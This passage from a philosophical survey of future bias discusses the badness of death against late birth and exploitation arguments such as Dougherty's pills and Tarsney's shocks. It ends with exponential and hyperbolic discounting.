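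The adoption agency's mistake raises a different problem, because you are the same person whichever of the two years you were born in, and you can still ask which you would prefer to discover. Rabenberg makes a similar point about hopes in general. Even if nobody could have begun to exist earlier than she did, she may not know when she began, so this impossibility can't explain why she doesn't hope that it was long ago. Nagel also had doubts. In a footnote that Cyr quotes, he says he suspects that the answer depends on our different attitudes to the past and the future, and credits Parfit with showing him how difficult the subject is.

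Frederik Kaufman developed Nagel's idea by distinguishing two senses of "person". In the thin sense, a person is whatever is essential to a human being, such as a body or a soul. In the thick sense, a person also includes memories, values and character. A woman alive today could have been the same person in the thin sense if she had been born in 1890, but her upbringing would have been different and she would have become a different person in the thick sense. Kaufman thinks that we care about persons in the thick sense, and that they lose years by dying but not by being born late.

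Cyr objects that people often wish for lives that would have made them very different. Someone may wish she had been born to richer parents, for example, even though she would then have grown up with other values. Kaufman could say she is imagining her present self in a richer family. But if her wish is reasonable, he has to explain why wishing for an earlier birth would be unreasonable.

### Brueckner and Fischer's appeal to future bias

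In "Why Is Death Bad?" (1986), Anthony Brueckner and Fischer take up the approach Nagel mentioned in his footnote. They imagine that you are in hospital to test a drug that gives you an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it. You wake up, and the nurse says that either you took the drug yesterday or you will take it tomorrow. They think you would clearly prefer to take it tomorrow. They conclude that death deprives us of future pleasures, which we care about, while late birth deprives us only of past pleasures, which we don't.

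The example is too weak to support this conclusion. Both pleasures last an hour, so someone who favoured the future only to break ties would prefer tomorrow's. So would someone who gave past pleasures 90% as much weight as future ones, and that person should mind a late birth nearly as much as an early death. Rabenberg's version is a better test because the choice is between two hours of extremely intense pleasure yesterday and one hour of less intense pleasure later today. Anyone who hopes for today's pleasure gives past pleasure less than half the weight of future pleasure, but may not be indifferent to it.

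Feldman argues that Brueckner and Fischer's principle doesn't solve the problem on any interpretation. If death is bad only because it deprives people of things they care about, it isn't bad for a baby, who has no concept of the future. Nor is it bad for a man who kills himself because he wrongly believes that only misery lies ahead. Brueckner and Fischer responded by changing the principle to say that death is bad because it deprives people of pleasures that it is *rational* for them to care about, whether or not they do.

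The new principle avoids these counterexamples, but it makes the solution depend on whether future bias is rational. As Cyr points out, Lucretius could agree that people care more about future pleasures than past ones but say they are wrong to. Brueckner and Fischer therefore need an independent defence of future bias, which has proved hard to find.

### Johansson, Purves and Cyr

In *Past and Future Non-Existence* (2013), Jens Johansson criticises both Kaufman's reply and Brueckner and Fischer's. His objections to the appeal to future bias, which Cyr quotes in *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*, concern what makes a life good for someone. If Johansson had been born earlier, it would have been rational for him to care about the extra pleasures he would have had. It isn't rational for him to care about them in his actual life, where he never had them, but he sees no reason why that should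 matter.

Fischer and Brueckner reply that Johansson has, without saying so, changed the time from which he judges the extra pleasures. They say he should judge them from the present, when they would be over, and not from a time when he would have been enjoying them or looking forward to them.

Johansson also imagines a case in which he has made himself indifferent to anything that might happen to his body, although he would care very much about the pain of torture if he felt it. Someone could torture him but doesn't. This is surely still good for him, so an event can be good or bad for a person even if he doesn't care about it.

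Cyr defended Brueckner and Fischer against this example in *Rationally Not Caring About Torture* (2014). The example counts against their revised principle only if it isn't rational for the man to care about torture but would be if it happened. Cyr thinks this is impossible. If the man's inability to feel pain makes it rational for him not to care about torture, it would also make it rational for him not to care during the torture.

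Duncan Purves replied that Cyr seems to assume that if it is rational to care about something at one time, it is rational to care about it at every time. This assumption would also refute Brueckner and Fischer's view. If you had been born earlier, it would have been rational to care about your early pleasures while you had them, so on this assumption it would be rational to care about them now.

Cyr answers that the assumption is false and that he doesn't need it. Someone who dislikes hoppy beer has no reason to care about drinking one, but he may have a reason in a few years if he comes to like it. Cyr replaces the assumption with a weaker one that applies only to events in the present or future. It still implies that the man should care about torture he might face, but it doesn't cover pleasures he might have had before he was born.

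This makes Brueckner and Fischer's position consistent but gives no new reason to believe it. Cyr's principle avoids Purves's conclusion by leaving out past events, and a neutralist will ask why it should leave them out. Johansson's first objection also remains a problem for the claim that late birth isn't *bad*. Ten hours of surgery yesterday were bad for Parfit's patient, even if it is rational for him not to mind them now. Late birth could likewise be bad for someone even if it is rational for her not to regret it. Future bias is therefore a more promising answer to the argument about attitudes than to the argument about badness.

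### Yi's Japanese lessons

Yi argues that future-biased people can have reason to regret a late birth. In his example, a historian was born in 1971 and will die in 2051. It is 2011, and he is about to spend a year learning Japanese so that he can talk to his Japanese colleagues. He will get no pleasure from the lessons, but they will make every later year more enjoyable. If he had been born in 1970 and still died in 2051, he would already have finished the lessons.

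Suppose, for illustration, that each year after the lessons is worth 12. The historian has 39 such years ahead of him, worth 468. With the earlier birth he would have 40, worth 480. So he should prefer the earlier birth even if he gives the past no weight.

Brueckner and Fischer reply that they only claim we are indifferent to a late birth if it makes no difference to the rest of our lives. The pleasure in their example is followed by amnesia so that it can't lead to any later pleasure.

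Yi (2016), in *The Symmetry Argument Against the Deprivation Account*, says that they can't restrict the comparison in this way. On the deprivation account, death is bad because of what *would* have happened without it, so we should judge late birth the same way. Beethoven's hearing loss was bad for him because he would have been better off without it, and it is irrelevant that he could have been worse off in some unlikely way. Yi adds that people constantly learn things that help them later, such as how to use chopsticks or drive a car, so being born earlier would often lead to more pleasure in the future.

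But the historian's advantage came from holding the date of his death fixed. If we ask what would have happened had he been born in 1970, we should also ask when he would have died. If he had still lived to 80, as he actually does, he would have died in 2050. In 2011 he would then have had 39 good years ahead of him, worth 468, the same as he has now.

Yi thinks philosophers should argue that an early death is *worse* than a late birth, whether or not a late birth is bad. This claim requires only a moderate future bias. He also gives a reason that depends little on future bias, which is that skills accumulate. Someone who learned to ride a bicycle as a child and to speak Japanese at 40 could use both skills in an extra year at the end of her life, but perhaps only one in an extra year in the past. However, skills also fade with age, and anything she learned in an extra early year could benefit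 her for longer.

### Being over for good

Frances Kamm argues in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that people mind that their lives will be over for good, as well as minding the loss of good years. She imagines a man who can have only a fixed amount of conscious life. He would rather go into a coma and live some of it much later, so that it isn't all over so soon. The coma gives him no extra conscious life, so the deprivation account can't explain his preference.

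It isn't clear that the man gains anything. Like the freeze in Karhu's example, the coma would seem to pass in an instant, so the end of his life would seem to him to come just as soon. His preference also seems to depend on an asymmetry like future bias. A neutralist will ask why never existing again after death should be worse than never having existed before birth.

Kamm sees another difference between birth and death, which is that death takes something from a person who already has it, whereas nobody exists before birth to lose anything. This difference doesn't depend on which moment is present. Caring about it therefore resembles wanting a life that gets better over time, which Callender thought was compatible with neutrality. Someone can think that losing life is worse than not yet having it without favouring the future.

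Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973) suggests a reason more closely tied to particular people. Williams distinguishes desires that depend on being alive from those that don't, which he calls *categorical desires*. Someone may want good food as long as she is alive, but this gives her no reason to stay alive. If she wants to finish a book or see her daughter grow up, she does have a reason to stay alive.

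An early death often prevents people from satisfying their categorical desires, while a late birth rarely does. The woman who wants to see her daughter grow up wouldn't have had this desire, or probably this daughter, if she had been born thirty years earlier. There are exceptions, such as someone who badly wants to have been at a famous concert that took place before she was born. But the explanation doesn't require people to care less about past pleasure than future pleasure.

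Categorical desires can't be the whole explanation of why death is bad. A baby has none, and an old man who just enjoys each day may have none either. Most people think death can still be bad for both.

### Rabenberg's demand for good reasons

Rabenberg thinks a solution should show both that someone could have a good reason to prefer a later death to an earlier birth and that this is one of the reasons people actually have the preference. Otherwise the solution might be a clever defence of an attitude that people hold for bad reasons. He also distinguishes hopes about how our lives actually are from wishes that they were different.

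People hope to have many years ahead of them, but they don't hope that they have already lived much longer than they think. Rabenberg gives an explanation that doesn't depend on future bias. If someone who thinks she is 30 has really existed for 50 years, she must be badly mistaken about her childhood, and perhaps about who her parents are. Most people have good reason to hope that they aren't so mistaken about their own lives. By contrast, someone who hopes to live for another thousand years only has to hope for great progress in medicine.

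This explanation seems right for errors of decades, but it doesn't account for smaller ones. An adopted man who learns that he is 31 rather than 30 has made a minor mistake with an ordinary cause, yet he still isn't likely to celebrate the extra year. It also can't explain why a patient with amnesia hopes to be younger, since she has no beliefs about her age that could be wrong.

Rabenberg assesses two explanations Elizabeth Harman offered for why we wish for a later death rather than an earlier birth. One appeals to our attachments. McMahan, quoted by Yi, says that if he had been born much earlier, his wife would have been too young for him to marry and he would never have had his children. He therefore doesn't wish for an earlier birth, even if that life would have been better. Rabenberg thinks this explanation may well work for people like McMahan, but he isn't sure how far such attachments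 should extend. Refusing to exchange a car you are fond of is different from being glad you didn't buy a better one in the first place. He adds that someone who loves only his parents, and has no important projects, could still have good reason to prefer a later death.

Harman's other explanation is that people who wish to die later are wishing for longer lives, whereas people who wish to have been born earlier usually aren't, because someone born in 1950 instead of 1970 would probably have died earlier too. Rabenberg rejects part of Harman's argument but accepts this conclusion, and thinks it explains why many people wish for a later death but not an earlier birth.

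He then considers someone who wishes she had been born ten years earlier, with the date of her death unchanged. The table above compares this life with one in which she dies ten years later, and both last 90 years. A future-biased person will say that the later death is better because it gives her more life ahead. Rabenberg replies that if this were a good reason, she should prefer a third life, in which she is born ten years later and dies twenty years later than in her actual life. That life also lasts 90 years, but she would now be 20 with 70 years to come. He finds it absurd to think there is any reason to wish for this life rather than simply to die ten years later.

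The third life is worth 20w + 70 and the life with a later death is worth 30w + 60, so a future-biased person should prefer the third. That preference isn't obviously absurd. People often say they wish they were ten years younger, though they may be thinking of their health. Rabenberg also allows, for the sake of argument, that a patient with amnesia has good reason to hope she is 40 rather than 50. If so, he needs to explain why the same reason doesn't apply to wishes. He suggests that there may be no fact about what time it would be "now" in a life that nobody is living.

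Rabenberg concludes that, apart from our attachments, probably nothing generally justifies preferring ten extra years at the end of a life to ten extra years at the beginning. He thinks people may have this preference because years added at the end are easier to imagine, which would explain the preference without justifying it.

### If future bias is irrational

Several of these solutions don't need future bias, but each leaves some cases unexplained.

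| Solution | Does it need future bias? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have been born much earlier | no | the frozen embryo |
| Death takes away pleasures it is rational to care about | yes, in its absolute form | needs a defence of future bias |
| Life will be over for good | probably | "never again" against "never before" |
| Death frustrates categorical desires | no | babies and people without such desires |
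| An earlier birth would cost us our attachments | no | people with few attachments |
| An earlier birth wouldn't make life longer | no | cases where the date of death is fixed |
| A longer past would mean being badly mistaken | no | small mistakes about age, and amnesia |

Someone who cares equally about her past and future could regret both early death and late birth, or be calm about both, so neutrality doesn't determine whether we should mind death. If she accepts the deprivation account, she has reason to regret missing any good years she would otherwise have had. She can still mind death much more than late birth. A woman who dies in an accident at 30 might otherwise have lived another fifty years, but if she had been born ten years earlier, she would probably not have lived any longer.

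Late birth and early death become equal losses when the date of death doesn't depend on the date of birth. Yi reports Shelly Kagan's example of an asteroid that will destroy humanity next week. Most people alive would have had longer lives if they had been born earlier. A 30-year-old woman who is neutral between past and future should regret not having been born ten years sooner as much as she would regret losing ten years at the end of her life. If she is absolutely future-biased, she should regret only the years she will lose to the asteroid.

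## Arguments from what a future-biased person would choose

People act on near bias whenever they take a smaller treat now instead of a larger one later. It is harder to see how anyone could act on future bias, and Moller argued that nobody can, because we never choose between a past event and a future one. One objection to near bias is that it leads people to reverse their own plans and end up worse off. If Moller is right, this objection does not apply to future bias.

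Still, a future-biased person's preferences change over time. Suppose a patient will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. On Monday she hopes for the shorter one, but on Wednesday she hopes she has already had the longer one. The change does no harm as long as she can't act on it, so critics of future bias have looked for cases where she can.

These arguments follow the *money pump*, an argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples will pay a little to swap her banana for an orange, the orange for an apple, and the apple for a banana. She ends up with the banana she started with and less money. A person is *exploitable* if she would accept a series of offers that, like this one, leaves her worse off by the preferences she has at every time.

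### Two pills

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that future-biased people are exploitable if they are also risk-averse. A risk-averse person would rather have a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay $9 or $11 than one that is equally likely to pay nothing or $20. Both tickets are worth $10 on average, but the first has a smaller gap between the good and bad outcomes. Dougherty's argument concerns people who would also accept a lower average payout to narrow the gap, for example by choosing a ticket that pays $8.50 or $10.50 over the one that pays nothing or $20. People who buy fire insurance do this, since they know the insurer expects to make a profit.

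Podgorski gives a simple version of the case. Dolores will have either a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday, with even odds. If she has the Monday operation, she will not remember it on Tuesday. Before Monday, the doctors offer her an unpleasant-tasting pill that would make a Monday operation ten minutes shorter and a Wednesday operation ten minutes longer. On Tuesday, they offer her a second unpleasant pill that would shorten a Wednesday operation by ten minutes but, if she has already had the Monday operation, would cause ten minutes of equally bad pain on Wednesday.

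| Pills she takes | Minutes of pain if she is in the Monday group | Minutes of pain if she is in the Wednesday group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120 on Monday | 60 on Wednesday |
| First only | 110 on Monday | 70 on Wednesday |
| Second only | 120 on Monday, 10 on Wednesday | 50 on Wednesday |
| Both | 110 on Monday, 10 on Wednesday | 60 on Wednesday |

Before Monday, all the pain is in the future, and the Monday operation is the worse outcome. The first pill narrows the gap between the outcomes from 60 minutes to 40, so she takes it. By Tuesday, if she is absolutely future-biased, only pain on Wednesday matters to her. She faces either no more pain or 70 minutes of it, so the Wednesday operation is now the worse outcome. The second pill changes these figures to 10 and 60, narrowing the gap from 70 minutes to 50, so she takes that too.

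She ends up with 120 or 60 minutes of pain in total, the same as if she had taken neither pill, but she has also had to swallow two unpleasant pills. If she is in the Monday group, the pills have also moved ten minutes of pain from Monday to Wednesday, which she minds on Tuesday.

In Dougherty's own version, both pills affect the same day, so the loss is easier to see. The patient will have either four hours of surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or only three hours on Thursday. If she takes both pills, her pain on Thursday goes from 60 minutes to 31 and then to 61 in the first case, and from 180 minutes to 211 and then to 181 in the second. Either way, she has an extra minute of pain on Thursday and gains nothing.

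The patient can know from the start that the doctors will offer her both pills. Dougherty considers whether she could then avoid the loss by refusing one or both, and finds that she wants to take each pill on the day it is offered, whatever she does about the other.

| | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| On Monday | first pill only, neither, both, second only |
| On Wednesday | second pill only, neither, both, first only |

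On both days she would rather take neither pill than take both, but on Monday she decides only about the first pill and on Wednesday only about the second. The patient on Monday and the same patient on Wednesday are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people each do what is better for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The argument works only if the patient's future bias is strong enough to change which outcome she considers the bad one. In Dougherty's version, she has to prefer four past hours and one future hour of pain to three future hours. If she gives past pain a weight of w, then 4w + 1 must be less than 3, so w must be below a half. With operations closer in length, the argument would also apply to people with milder biases. It would still not apply to someone who favours the future only to break ties, because she would always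 consider the longer operation the bad outcome.

### Whether to blame the bias or the risk aversion

Dougherty sees four ways to respond. We could say that it isn't irrational to be exploitable in this way, that risk aversion is irrational, that only the combination of risk aversion and future bias is irrational, or that future bias is irrational. He chooses the last "somewhat hesitantly".

Rejecting risk aversion altogether would mean that people are irrational to buy fire insurance. But one could reject it only for pleasure and pain, as Podgorski reports that Greene and Sullivan do, although they also oppose future bias. They start from the standard theory of choice, on which a rational person maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone prefers an hour of pain for certain to an even chance of no pain or two hours.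 On this theory, she must count two hours as more than twice as bad as one. But two hours are exactly twice as bad, so Greene and Sullivan conclude that she is making a mistake.

Podgorski replies that the numbers in the standard theory needn't measure how bad a person considers each outcome. Economists often use them only to describe and predict choices. The same numbers could describe someone who thinks two hours of pain are exactly twice as bad as one but dislikes taking chances. Lara Buchak has also developed a theory on which people can rationally give weight to risk itself. Risk aversion about pain therefore remains defensible, though controversial.

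A 2023 paper, *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps*, defends the view that future bias and risk aversion are irrational only in combination. Similarly, someone with circular preferences among three fruits is wrong to have all three preferences together, though she could have any one of them, such as preferring apples to oranges, without being wrong. Dougherty accepts this about fruit but doesn't see why the same should hold for future bias and risk aversion, where forbidding only the combination seems ad hoc. The paper replies that it is just as hard to see why we should criticise a future-biased person who is not risk-averse, and who therefore never takes the pills.

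The same paper describes an experiment in which 75 philosophy students decided whether to take Dougherty's pills. 49% took the first, 45% took the second, and 25% took both. The researchers thought that if few people combined the two preferences, this might mean that people sense something wrong with the combination. But students who took the first pill were not significantly more or less likely to take the second.

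The second pill is also a poor test of future bias by itself. A future-biased student who didn't mind risk would have had no reason to take it, since it left her average future pain unchanged. So we can't infer from the 45% how many students were future-biased. But the result suggests that some people would accept both offers, even after answering questions that checked their understanding of the offers.

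Dougherty can also reply to the charge that he blames the wrong preference, because the two preferences contribute to the loss in different ways. The patient is equally risk-averse on Monday and Wednesday. Her future bias makes her change her mind about which outcome is worse, and her risk aversion only lets her act on the change. If so, we should expect other cases in which future-biased people act against their own interests without being risk-averse.

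### Ten thousand shocks

*Thank goodness that's Newcomb* (Tarsney 2017) describes a choice between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future, a choice Moller thought impossible. In Podgorski's version, a demon has given Tim thousands of equally painful electric shocks over several days, and Tim has lost count. Before letting him go, the demon offers him one more shock.

The number of past shocks depends on what Tim does now. The demon got the number from a minion who arrived in a time machine a few days ago, and he is about to send the minion back with instructions to give Tim 10,000 earlier shocks if Tim takes the last shock, or 10,005 if he refuses. Someone who is temporally neutral will take the last shock, for a total of 10,001 instead of 10,005. If Tim gives each past shock a weight of w and a future shock a weight of 1, the five extra past shocks count for 5w, so he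 will refuse if w is below 0.2.

Tarsney finds it intuitively reasonable for Tim to refuse. He also thinks the case counts against defending future bias as a useful rule of thumb that reflects how causes come before their effects. If we should care less about the past because we can't affect it, that gives Tim no reason to ignore five shocks he could prevent.

So far Tim has only acted on his preference, and nobody has exploited him. Podgorski adds an earlier offer to turn the case into an argument against future bias. On the first day, the demon offers to make the next three shocks painless if Tim accepts two extra shocks at the end, after he decides about the last one. All five shocks are still in the future and two are better than three, so he accepts. Several days later he refuses the last shock.

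| First offer | Last shock | Painful shocks before the last decision | Painful shocks after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | refuses | 10,002 | 2 | 10,004 |
| accepts | takes | 9,997 | 3 | 10,000 |
| rejects | refuses | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005 |
| rejects | takes | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |

Tim gets 10,004 shocks, but he would have had 10,001 if he had made the opposite decision both times. On the first day, when almost all the shocks are in the future, he would rather have three fewer. When he makes his last decision, he compares 10,002 past shocks and two future ones with 10,000 past shocks and one future one. The first is worse whatever weight he gives to the past, because it contains more of both.

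As with Dougherty's patient, knowing about both offers in advance doesn't help Tim. On the first day, accepting leaves him with one fewer shock in total, whether he later takes the last shock or refuses it. On the last day, refusing spares him a future shock in exchange for five past ones, whether or not he accepted the first offer. His preferences again form a prisoner's dilemma, this time without risk aversion.

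### Doing without the time machine

A defender of future bias may distrust a case that depends on time travel. According to Podgorski, Tarsney also shows how to construct a similar case without time travel, but doing so requires accepting a controversial theory about choice.

The controversy is about *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You can take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with a clear box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. According to *causal decision theory*, you should do what will bring about the best results. Since you can't change what is in the closed box, you should take both. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should do what would give you the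 most favorable evidence about how things will turn out. People who take only the closed box nearly always find $1 million in it, so you should take it alone.

We can replace the time machine with a predictor in the same way. Suppose the demon predicted, before the torture began, whether Tim would take the last shock. He gave Tim 10,000 shocks if he predicted Tim would take it and 10,005 if he predicted Tim would refuse.

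If Tim follows evidential decision theory, he will treat taking the shock as good evidence that he has had only 10,000. If he is neutral, he will take it, provided the demon's predictions are right more than 60% of the time. If he is strongly future-biased, he will refuse. His bias therefore affects his choice, as it did with the time machine. But if he follows causal decision theory, he will reason that the past shocks are already fixed and that taking the last one would only add to them, so he will refuse whether or not he is future-biased.

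Someone who accepts causal decision theory and distrusts time travel can therefore set Tarsney's case aside. Philosophers also disagree about how people should choose when time travel is possible. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price argue that it is rational to follow evidential decision theory in some cases of time travel or foreknowledge, but *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* disputes this. Even so, an imaginary case can reveal a defect in someone's preferences even if it is impossible, and everyone in this debate already relies on imaginary cases involving operations and drugs that affect memory.

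### The last night of the week

Greene and Sullivan's *scheduling problem*, from *Against Time Bias*, concerns a single decision and needs neither time travel nor a loss that builds up over several choices. Podgorski retells the story of Jack, who on Monday morning wins a free meal at a French restaurant and can have it on any night of the week. The meal would be equally good and convenient every night.

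Jack books the meal for Monday. On Tuesday he wishes the meal were still ahead of him, so he regrets his choice, meaning that he would prefer to have chosen another night. He would have the same regret after any night but the last. After the last night, the meal would be in the past whichever night he had chosen, so he would have nothing to regret.

Greene and Sullivan also hold that people who know all the effects of their options may rationally avoid an option they know they will regret in favour of one they know they will never regret. If so, Jack may put the meal off until the last night just to avoid regret, which they consider absurd. They think he would have to put it off even if it would be worse by then. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps* illustrates this with Freddie, a future-biased dog who accepts a slightly smaller bone so that he can chew it after another dog has had her turn.

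Podgorski objects that Jack would also regret choosing the last night's meal if it were worse. Suppose the meal is worth 10 on Monday and 8 on the last night. When Jack books the last night's meal, both options are in the future, and he prefers Monday's. So he will regret either choice at some point. Unless he is absolutely future-biased, he will also regret choosing the last night once the week is over. If he gives past meals half the weight of future ones, Monday's meal would then be worth 5 to him and the last night's 4.

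If the meal would be equally good every night, Jack loses nothing by waiting, and it is no longer clear why waiting would be absurd. The principle also doesn't require him to wait, because it says only that people *may* avoid regret.

The principle is also very strong, since it allows people to avoid regret no matter what they give up to do so. Podgorski's counterexample comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you get lemon sorbet and a pill that makes you love it, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. On the second, you get the ice cream and a pill that makes you hate it, but hate the sorbet slightly more. You will regret only the first choice, because you will wish you had the ice cream. But it would be strange to choose a dessert you will hate over one you will love just to avoid that regret. Someone can want to live without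 too many regrets and still give more weight to other things.

### Victoria's exchange rates

In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty looks for everyday cases where future bias affects people's choices. He asks how people trade pleasures and pains for other goods, such as money or a tidy garden. His example is Victoria, for whom five hours of past pain or pleasure count as much as one future hour.

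On Friday, Victoria decides how to spend an hour on Saturday. An hour of sunbathing is worth 10 to her. Mowing the lawn would be unpleasant (−10), but a tidy lawn is worth 15, so mowing is worth 5 overall and she chooses to sunbathe. Once the hour is over, she gives its pleasure or unpleasantness only a fifth of the weight she gave it on Friday. The sunbathing is now worth 2 to her, while mowing would have been worth 13 (−2 + 15), because she would still have the tidy lawn. She now wishes she had mowed, even though she has learned nothing new about either option.

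On Sunday she volunteers to clear litter from a riverbank, which she finds unpleasant. She decides beforehand that five hours would be a fair contribution. After five hours, she concludes that she hasn't done enough, because five past hours count only as much to her as one future hour, and she goes back to work. By this reasoning, she would have to work 25 hours to do her share.

That evening she goes to a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. She expects 50 minutes of pleasure, which she values at $1 a minute, so she takes out $50. After the meal she decides it is worth only $10 and leaves that instead.

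Dougherty thinks Victoria is irrational to change her mind in these ways. She should ask what an experience is worth to her "period", not what it is worth at this moment, because the money she spends today won't be available to her later self. She needs to settle on a rate that her past, present and future selves can share. He then argues from this to neutrality about pleasures and pains in general:

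1. If you are indifferent between some amount of a good and a future experience, you should also be indifferent between the same amount of the good and the experience once it is past.
2. If you are indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, you should be indifferent between A and C.
3. So you should be indifferent between having an experience in the past and having it in the future.

If Victoria would pay a dollar for a minute of future pleasure and values a minute of past pleasure at a dollar, she can't consistently prefer the future minute to the past one. She would be like someone who thinks a dollar and a euro are each worth 100 yen but would rather have the euro.

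A defender of future bias will reject the first premise, since a pleasure that matters less when it is past should also be worth less money. Dougherty replies that we should judge Victoria's behaviour before thinking about operations in hospital, and that if it seems irrational, we should be less confident that future bias is rational. This seems fair, and Victoria's behaviour does seem odd.

But we can explain why it seems odd without giving up future bias if we distinguish how good the meal was for Victoria from how much she cares about it now. When a restaurant asks what a meal was worth to her, she would naturally answer with how good it was for her, which doesn't change after the meal. The same is true of how much she has done for the river. Defenders of absolute future bias already have to accept that someone can reasonably be indifferent to a past pain that was very bad for him. So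 they can agree that Victoria should pay $50 and deny that this commits her to caring as much about the past meal as about a future one.

The distinction helps less with the sunbathing, where Victoria doesn't have to judge how good anything was for anyone. She regrets choosing the sunbathing because she now cares less about it. A defender has to say either that this regret is reasonable or that she should judge past decisions by what mattered to her when she made them.

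Dougherty also claims that people normally keep their exchange rates fixed, but in a footnote he cites experiments by the psychologist Eugene Caruso and colleagues in which people did not. If many people value past and future experiences differently, it is harder to argue that fixed rates are simply how we think about such exchanges.

### Whether exploitable people are irrational

Dolores and Tim end up worse off by their own preferences at every time. The critics aim to show this because defenders of future bias already accept that future-biased people sometimes have more pain in total. But the arguments succeed only if rational people can never be exploited, and several philosophers deny that.

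Podgorski points out that ordinary changes of preference can make people exploitable too. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will pay to swap an orange for an apple and then pay to swap it back. More seriously, a young woman may sacrifice time with her family for her career, and later make sacrifices to undo this. People's values often change as they get older, especially when they have children, and most of us don't consider this irrational. If these people are rational despite being exploitable, future-biased people might be too.

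According to Podgorski, Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden suggest another reply, that losing out over a series of choices is a sign of irrationality only if the person controlled all the choices at a single time. Before Monday, Dolores decides whether to take the first pill, but she can't decide then what she will do on Tuesday. If she could, she would take the first pill and make sure she refused the second.

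Dougherty warns that this reply may also excuse the woman with circular preferences. She too could avoid losing money if she could control her later trades, so we could no longer use the money pump to show that she is irrational. But she still differs from Dolores, who would have no trouble choosing if she could decide about both pills at once. Even if someone offered the woman all three fruits at once, she would prefer another to whichever one she chose.

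Hedden defends a more general view, *time-slice rationality*, on which the requirements of rationality apply to a person only at a single moment. According to Podgorski, one of Hedden's arguments is that what it is rational for you to do depends on your own perspective, meaning your beliefs, desires and other mental states. Your current perspective doesn't include what you wanted last year, just as it doesn't include what your neighbour wants.

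Hedden's other argument concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds a duplicate somewhere else. Philosophers disagree about whether the duplicate is you. If rationality required your preferences to fit together over time, we would have to settle that question before we could say whether the duplicate's preferences were rational, but Hedden thinks we don't have to.

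On this view, someone with circular preferences is irrational because she has them all at once. Dolores's preferences don't conflict on any one day, so she is no more irrational than two patients who each take a pill that is bad for the other.

Dougherty finds it implausible to treat a person at different times as if she were several people. In his later paper, he takes up Brink's point that agents exist over time, since nobody could brush her teeth in an instant. Hedden could accept this and still hold that we should judge the person brushing her teeth by her reasons at each moment. But Dougherty also argues that people make plans for their whole lives and see themselves as the ones who will carry them out. Someone who sees herself this way has reason to be troubled when her plans defeat each other, even if her preferences on each day are consistent.

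Pettigrew has a different objection, which Podgorski describes in connection with near bias. Pettigrew thinks it is a sign of irrationality if some other preferences would have served you better in every situation, judged by the preferences you actually have. But exploitable preferences needn't fail this test. If Tim were neutral, he would avoid ending up with 10,004 shocks. But if the demon had offered only the last decision, the neutral Tim would have taken the shock, which would be a mistake judged by the future-biased Tim's preferences.

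### What a future-biased person must endorse

Defenders of the exploitation arguments need to explain why Dolores is irrational while a woman who comes to care more about her family than her career is not. Dougherty suggests an answer in his paper about the pills. Someone who was left-wing when young and is now conservative no longer endorses her earlier preferences. But a future-biased person thinks it appropriate to favour the future on both Monday and Wednesday, although this leads her to make conflicting choices.

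Podgorski develops this idea so that it also answers Hedden. He suggests that someone who has a bias now is committed to endorsing the same bias at later times. She can't now dismiss her later bias as a mistake, though she doesn't have to keep it. He also suggests that it is irrational to endorse, at a single time, a pattern of preferences that would make one exploitable. If both claims are true, Dolores is irrational before anyone offers her a pill, because of what she endorses at that moment. He compares this with Kant's view that someone who acts on a principle must be able to endorse everyone else's acting on it too.

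The same idea could improve the argument about regret. In the cafeteria, you would regret getting the sorbet only because of a preference the pill gave you. If you don't have that preference now, you aren't committed to endorsing the regret, so you needn't choose the other menu to avoid it. But if Jack is future-biased on Monday, he might be committed to endorsing the regret he will feel on Tuesday. It is more plausible that he may avoid regrets he already endorses than that he may avoid any regret at all.

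It is hard to say what endorsing a preference involves. If it means believing that the preference is rational, then Podgorski's second claim implies that it is irrational to believe that exploitable preferences are rational. But someone could have good grounds for that belief, such as the testimony of philosophers like Pettigrew, even if it is false.

Endorsing a preference could instead mean wanting to have it. But being future-biased now doesn't commit someone to wanting to be future-biased later. Before Monday, both of Dolores's possible operations are in the future, and she wants as little pain as possible, whichever day it comes. She can foresee that on Tuesday her future bias will lead her to take a pill that undoes what she is doing now. So if she could choose her Tuesday preferences in advance, she would choose to be neutral between past and future pain.

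## Discounting within the future

Near bias can make a person's preferences at different times conflict in everyday life, without the two pills or the demon with a time machine used in Dolores's and Tim's cases. For example, someone might decide on Monday to skip dessert on Friday, then order it when Friday comes. Whether she changes her mind in this way depends on exactly how she discounts the future, and many economists think near bias is rational only in a form that prevents such changes.

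### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

A discount function gives the weight of a good according to its delay from now. An *exponential* function multiplies the good's value by the same factor for every unit of delay. If the factor is f, a good of size A after a delay of D is now worth

A × f^D

Economists often write f as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. If ρ is zero, f is 1 and the person doesn't discount at all.

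A *hyperbolic* function falls steeply at first and then levels off. In its simplest form, the good is now worth

A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means a steeper fall.

Suppose Erin and Hal can each have 5 units of pleasure in one month or 10 units in two months. Erin discounts exponentially, with a monthly discount factor of 0.6. Hal discounts hyperbolically, with a discount parameter k of 2 per month.

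| | Value of the 5 units | Value of the 10 units | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin, now | 3 | 3.6 | the 10 units |
| Erin, a month later | 5 | 6 | the 10 units |
| Hal, now | 1.67 | 2 | the 10 units |
| Hal, a month later | 5 | 3.33 | the 5 units |

Hal plans to wait for the larger pleasure, but he takes the smaller one when it arrives. This *preference reversal* happens half a month before the smaller pleasure is due, when he values each at 2.5.

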